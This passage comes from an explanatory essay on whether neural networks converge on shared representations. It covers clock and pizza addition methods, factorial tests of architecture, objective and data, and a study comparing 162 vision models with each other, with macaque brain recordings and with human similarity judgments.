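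- **Add the angles.** 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
- **Average the points.** The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle again gives 420 degrees, and so 2.

Both methods give the right answer, but with the second, the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When they are almost opposite each other on the circle, the point halfway between them is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The first method, adding the angles, does not have this problem. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the first method the clock and the second the pizza, and found both in trained networks. Small changes to a network's settings or initial weights could switch it from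 one method to the other, and some networks used both at once.

The same year, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues studied a wider class of tasks, in which a network has to combine two operations from a mathematical group, such as finding the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. There are several basic ways to write each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks consistently used this kind of multiplication, but that which of the basic ways a network learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily from run to run. They called this mixed evidence for universality.

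A network has the same kind of freedom with circles. It can place successive hours 150 degrees apart instead of 30, and the method still works. For example, 9 is then at 270 degrees and 5 is at 30, and their sum is 300, which is the position of 2. With 113 numbers instead of 12, there are 56 different spacings, not counting mirror images. If each network picked five of them at random, every network would still place the numbers on circles, but the chance that two networks would pick the same five would be about 1 in 3.8 million.

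Whether the algorithm is universal therefore depends on how much detail its description includes, as with Mark Baker's rule about verbs and their objects. Even the general description excludes some networks, such as one that had memorised the table of answers. But these tasks have an exact structure that favours a few neat solutions, and predicting ordinary text may not. So a network's method for adding on a clock is weak evidence about how many methods language models have for forming a question.

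## Tracing shared representations to architecture, objective or data

A representation that recurs across random seeds could still come from the networks' shared architecture, objective or data. To find out which, researchers have to change each one separately and see whether the representation disappears.

### A factorial test

A factorial experiment tries every combination of several factors. Suppose researchers want to know why image networks develop a feature that groups pictures of animals together. They could vary the architecture (convolutional network or transformer), the objective (naming the object in a picture or filling in a missing part) and the training data (two different sets of pictures). Training with five random seeds for each of the eight combinations would give them 40 networks. They would then check which networks have the feature, using shuffled inputs to set the threshold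 for counting it as present.

| Where the feature recurs | What this supports |
|---|---|
| Across seeds, with everything else the same | The feature does not depend on the accidents of one run, but its cause is still open |
| Across architectures, with similar data and the same objective | The data or the objective |
| Across objectives, with the same architecture and data | The data or the architecture |
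| Across unrelated data and different objectives, with one architecture | The architecture |
| In only one combination | Several factors working together |
| In all 40 networks | Something that all the networks have in common |

Suppose the feature recurs across seeds, and the researchers then train the same architecture on unrelated data. If the feature has a 0.95 probability of reappearing when the architecture is responsible and a 0.1 probability when the original data are responsible, finding it again gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favor of the architecture. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely should now give the architecture a probability of about 0.9.

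Factors can also work together. Suppose equal numbers of convolutional networks and transformers are trained on each of two sets of pictures, and only the convolutional networks trained on the first set have the feature. Then half the convolutional networks have it and none of the transformers do, so the architecture seems to matter. The data seem to matter just as much, because half the networks trained on the first set have it and none trained on the second do. The feature depends on both, and asking which one it comes from makes no more sense than asking which of two genotypes is taller when their norms of reaction cross.

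*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes a possible effect of architecture. The researchers trained a predictor on top of each of several pretrained vision models to predict how a scene would change. The shared objective made the predictors that used transformers more alike, but the one that used a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, did not become more like them. The comparison included only one ResNet, so something other than its architecture could be the reason.

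### What the test can miss

Researchers should first compare networks that differ only in their random seed, because retraining alone can change a representation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports image classifiers that performed about equally well but had very different representations. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, while another trained the same way placed them between cars and horses. These networks represented each picture with just two numbers, so such arbitrary arrangements may be less common in larger networks.

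Truly unrelated datasets are also hard to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that photographs and sound recordings share some statistical structure, such as patterns at many scales. A feature found both in networks trained on photographs and in networks trained on sounds could therefore still come from the data. Researchers could use artificial data without this structure, but a network might learn nothing useful from them.

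Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which the training data differed less. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of a network trained on pictures of objects to the later layers of one trained on pictures of places, with a simple trained connection in between. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. The two networks therefore had compatible representations despite their different training sets, but both sets consisted of photographs, which all have edges, surfaces and shadows.

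The 40 networks would also share a learning rule, which includes the size of the training steps and the method for drawing the initial weights. Simon and colleagues list the learning rule alongside architecture, data and task as one of the components of any deep learning system. Shi and colleagues proved for one simple kind of network that the training procedure determines which kinds of similarity separate runs reliably reach. The order of training can matter too. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks that recognised handwritten digits equally accurately had different representations depending on their training history. The differences lasted through 50,000 further updates, though they might still disappear eventually.

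Some combinations of architecture, objective and data are impossible. A network cannot learn to match pictures with captions if its data have no captions, so changing the objective may mean changing the data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses a partial version of the design, with 35 vision models whose architecture and objective vary while the data stay the same. The architectures still do not divide neatly into two types, because one convolutional network includes features of transformers and one transformer includes features of convolutional networks.

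### What 162 vision models have in common

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, by Florian Mahner, Johannes Roth and colleagues, compares 162 existing models. These models did not cover every combination in a factorial design, so the researchers looked for groups that differed mainly in one respect.

They showed each model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activity of the last layer before the output. From this they calculated how similar each pair of pictures was to the model, and then approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions:

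similarity of pictures i and j ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + ... + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀

Each w is a non-negative number that measures how strongly a picture belongs to one dimension. If one dimension stands for food, two pictures of bread will both have high values on it, and the product of those values will make the pictures count as similar.

To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues paired the models' dimensions one to one to maximize total agreement. They measured agreement by the squared cosine between two dimensions' lists of 22,248 values. Matching each dimension to its best counterpart without the one-to-one rule would leave 43% of the other model's dimensions unmatched and use others repeatedly. They then corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the pictures, much as Gröger and colleagues had done. A dimension's universality score is its average score across the other 161 models.

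The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. A score of 0.54 could mean moderate agreement with every other model, or near-perfect agreement with about half of them and none with the rest. The scores therefore treat universality as a matter of degree and do not show that any dimension is present in every model.

Repeating the decomposition on a single model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even a perfect match between models would probably score less than 1. The highest score between models is 64% of that median. The study did not compare copies of a model trained from different seeds, whose agreement would probably be lower than 0.84. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement between models comes from their design or data and how much would appear between two training runs of the same model.

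The researchers also asked people to look at the pictures that ranked highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. People found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped pictures by what they showed, such as animals or food, sometimes together with a visual property such as colour. However, the universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's overall pattern of similarities than the others. So the dimensions that models share most are mainly about kinds of objects, but much of what each model represents is specific to that model.

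### Which differences between models mattered

Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's 50 scores and compared the averages within groups of similar models. The p-values below are the probability of a result at least this extreme if the factor made no difference, and all but the last are corrected for the number of tests.

| What varied | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models that had learned to classify the same pictures | No significant difference (p = 0.33) |
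| Task | 23 copies of one architecture with the same training pictures | Large difference between types of task (p < 0.001) |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 copies of one architecture with the same training pictures | No significant difference (p = 0.065) |
| Use of captions | 9 transformers with the same training data | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Amount of data | 6 pairs of models with similar architectures | No significant difference (p > 0.99) |
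| Source of data | 7 models with the same architecture and objective | Scores varied less than in random groups of seven (p = 0.009) |

Task had a clear effect in Taskonomy, a benchmark with 25 networks that each learned a different visual task. The analysis left out two networks whose tasks did not belong to any group. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation among the other 23. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those that worked on flat images, for example by removing noise, had the least.

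This result depends partly on which models were in the comparison. At least 64 of the 162 models had learned to classify objects, so a network trained on that task could share dimensions with many others trained to do the same. If most of the models had learned to remove noise, the noise-removing network might have had the most universal dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that the objective affects what a network represents, but weaker evidence that classifying objects leads to representations that any vision model would share.

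The other factors may still have an effect, even though their results were not significant. Architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 29%. The use of captions accounted for an estimated 38%, a large effect if real, but nine models were too few to tell. Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single factor accounts for universality, which is reasonable if it means that no factor explains all of it. Several could still explain part of it.

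Comparing averages can also hide an effect of architecture completely. Suppose there are ten convolutional networks and ten transformers, and the agreement between two networks is 0.4 if they have the same type of architecture and 0.1 if they do not. Each network's average agreement with the other 19 is then (9 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1) / 19, or about 0.24. The two types have identical averages even though architecture determines how much any two networks agree.

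Comparisons of individual pairs do find such an effect. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that type of architecture best predicted how similar two vision models were. Transformers closely resembled each other, convolutional networks did so a little less, and similarity between the two types was low. Some of these models were not independent, though. LLaVA, for example, builds on an already trained vision model. Mahner and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.83) when they compared each model only with models of other architectures, but the ranking could stay the same even if all the scores fell.

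The evidence from language models is thinner. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares FLAN-T5, whose encoder takes in the text on both sides of each word, with three models that read text from left to right. The three were more similar to each other than to FLAN-T5 when measured by CKA, but not when measured by neighbour overlap. FLAN-T5 was also trained differently from the others, so this comparison of four models cannot show that architecture caused the difference.

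Mahner and colleagues came closest to testing unrelated training sets when they compared four copies of one architecture. The copy trained only on faces had an average score of 0.056, the one trained on scenes 0.086, and the two trained on varied pictures 0.102 and 0.106. Narrower data may therefore lead to less universal dimensions, although the training sets also differed in size. Each copy was compared with the 162 other models. To trace a dimension to the architecture, they would also have needed to check whether the face-trained and scene-trained copies shared it with each other.

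### What untrained networks share

If a representation comes from the architecture alone, it should be present before training. Mahner and colleagues gave random weights to all 79 distinct architectures in their collection and repeated the analysis. The untrained networks had almost nothing in common with the trained ones. Their average similarity score was 0.047, compared with 0.030 for random numbers and 0.031 for the raw pixels of the pictures.

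But the untrained networks had a lot in common. Their average score was 0.223, slightly higher than the trained models' 0.196, although the two are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of models. Since these networks had learned nothing, the agreement must come from what their architectures share and from the pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that a network's representation depends on the test inputs as well as on the network. Two pictures of a bright object on a dark background may look similar to almost any network, much as simple layouts can produce selective units in networks with random weights.

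Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science and other subjects. The models' representations were more similar with random weights than after training. Average CKA between models fell from 0.864 to 0.612, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang inferred that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

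Training evidently made these models less similar, but the similarity that remains may not be left over from before training. The trained vision models resembled one another, and so did the untrained ones, but in different ways. Training could likewise have replaced the language models' original similarities with new ones. To find out, researchers need to compare trained models with untrained ones, as well as comparing models within each group.

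A difference between trained and untrained networks does not rule out a contribution from the architecture. An architecture may make a network likely to learn a certain representation without producing it before training, just as a baby can have a tendency to gout without having gout. Testing untrained networks can reveal structure present at the start, but detecting a tendency requires training the architecture on different data.

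### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues proposed several causes that could make networks more alike as they grow. One is that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. If a million representations were possible and each new task ruled out nine-tenths of those remaining, only ten would be left after five tasks. The Taskonomy networks learned one task each, and their low universality fits this explanation. But they all learned from the same benchmark's pictures, so a lack of variety in the pictures could also be the cause.

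Another possible cause is capacity. Small networks may each find a different imperfect solution, while larger networks can all get close to the best one. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* reports that wider networks had more similar representations in experiments with artificial data. But Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between universality and the number of weights, and researchers still dispute whether the overall geometry of representations converges as models grow.

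Huh and colleagues also suggested that networks are biased toward simple fits to the data, and that larger networks have a stronger bias. Without this bias, two large networks could give the same answers using very different representations. This inductive bias belongs to the networks' endowment even if everything they represent comes from their data. Comparing convolutional networks with transformers would not reveal its influence if both have it. An empiricist could accept this explanation, since a general bias toward simplicity is not an idea about any particular subject.

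Huh and colleagues' main proposal was that networks come to represent the same world. They gave a mathematical argument for networks that learn to distinguish things that occur close together in time from things paired at random. With enough data, such a network's similarities approach

similarity of a and b ≈ log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

Suppose two events each occur in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1% of scenes. If they occur together in 4% instead, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 4, and the network represents them as more similar than unrelated events. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Any two pictures occur together as often as the two matching sentences do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences will arrive at the same similarities.

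Huh and colleagues tested this with colours. They calculated how similar colours were from how often they occurred together in photographs, and compared the results with similarities from language models trained only on text. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours. But real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. A photograph cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech, for example. The argument also applies only to objectives of a certain kind. On this argument, then, the agreement comes from the objective and the data together, not from the world alone.

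The shared-world explanation also suggests that models should agree most where they represent the world well. Usama and Chang found the opposite overall. Average CKA was 0.897 on questions that most models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right. The pattern was clear for science and common misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs a separate test.

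### Agreement with brains and with people

Mahner and colleagues reasoned that if universal dimensions come from the visual world, animals that see the same world should have them too. They used recordings from two macaques that had looked at the same 22,248 photographs, taken from the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recorded activity better, with a correlation of 0.74.

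The same was true of human judgments, with a correlation of 0.76. People had picked the odd one out of three pictures. The average model made the same choice as people 42% of the time when using only the more universal half of its dimensions, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

Untrained networks help to separate the effects of learning from those of architecture and pictures. Among these networks, how much a network shared with the others was almost uncorrelated with how well it predicted the monkeys' brain activity (a correlation of 0.06), but was correlated with how well it predicted human judgments (0.67). So at least some of the link with human judgments could arise without learning. The link with the monkeys' brain activity is better evidence that training leads networks to something that animals also represent.

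Yet these models are not a random sample of possible vision systems. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that perform like people, and that they favour designs that suit the available hardware. People also took the training photographs and labelled many of them. Agreement with people may therefore reflect human choices about what to photograph and what to call it, as well as the structure of the world. Labels are a less likely explanation for the monkey results, because the monkeys had not learned them, but the test photographs still showed objects that people have names for.

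Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgments of similarity. The models' average universality score rose from 0.203 to 0.258, and eight of the nine improved. This could be because human judgments and vision models both reflect the same visual world, or because the other models were already somewhat human-like, since people had chosen their tasks and data. Telling these explanations apart would require models trained on images that people did not select, for purposes that people have little interest in.

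Many of the models also have overlapping training data and similar designs, which creates a version of Galton's problem. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li and colleagues as showing that overlap in datasets and tasks makes models more similar. A count of 162 models therefore overstates the number of independent cases.

### What a shared representation is about

Even a complete factorial test would explain only why a pattern of activity recurs, not what it represents. Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a pattern occurs whenever a network is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in poor light. If the pattern represents dogs, the network is wrong about the horse. But the pattern might instead represent anything that is either a dog or a poorly lit horse, and then the network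 has made no mistake. Finding the same pattern in 161 other networks would not help, because it would be equally ambiguous in all of them.

One response is that what a state represents depends on its function. A state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal with dogs, even if horses sometimes activate it. In animals, evolution can give a state such a function. Networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren rely on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that learning from success and failure can also give states functions. Researchers would then have to examine how later parts of a network use a pattern, as well as which inputs produce it.

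Usama and Chang tried something like this. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. When they removed the part of the activity that the classifier relied on, the models changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of their answers, depending on which questions were included. The models therefore made little use of this information, but the classifier had barely beaten guessing, so there was little shared information to remove.

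A similar experiment would be more informative for a representation that many networks clearly share. Researchers could remove the animal feature from each of the 40 networks in the factorial test and see which mistakes result. If all the networks began to confuse animals with other things but could still tell cars from chairs, that would be evidence that the feature has the same function in all of them. If each network made different mistakes, the shared pattern would probably have different functions across the networks and might not represent animals in all of them.
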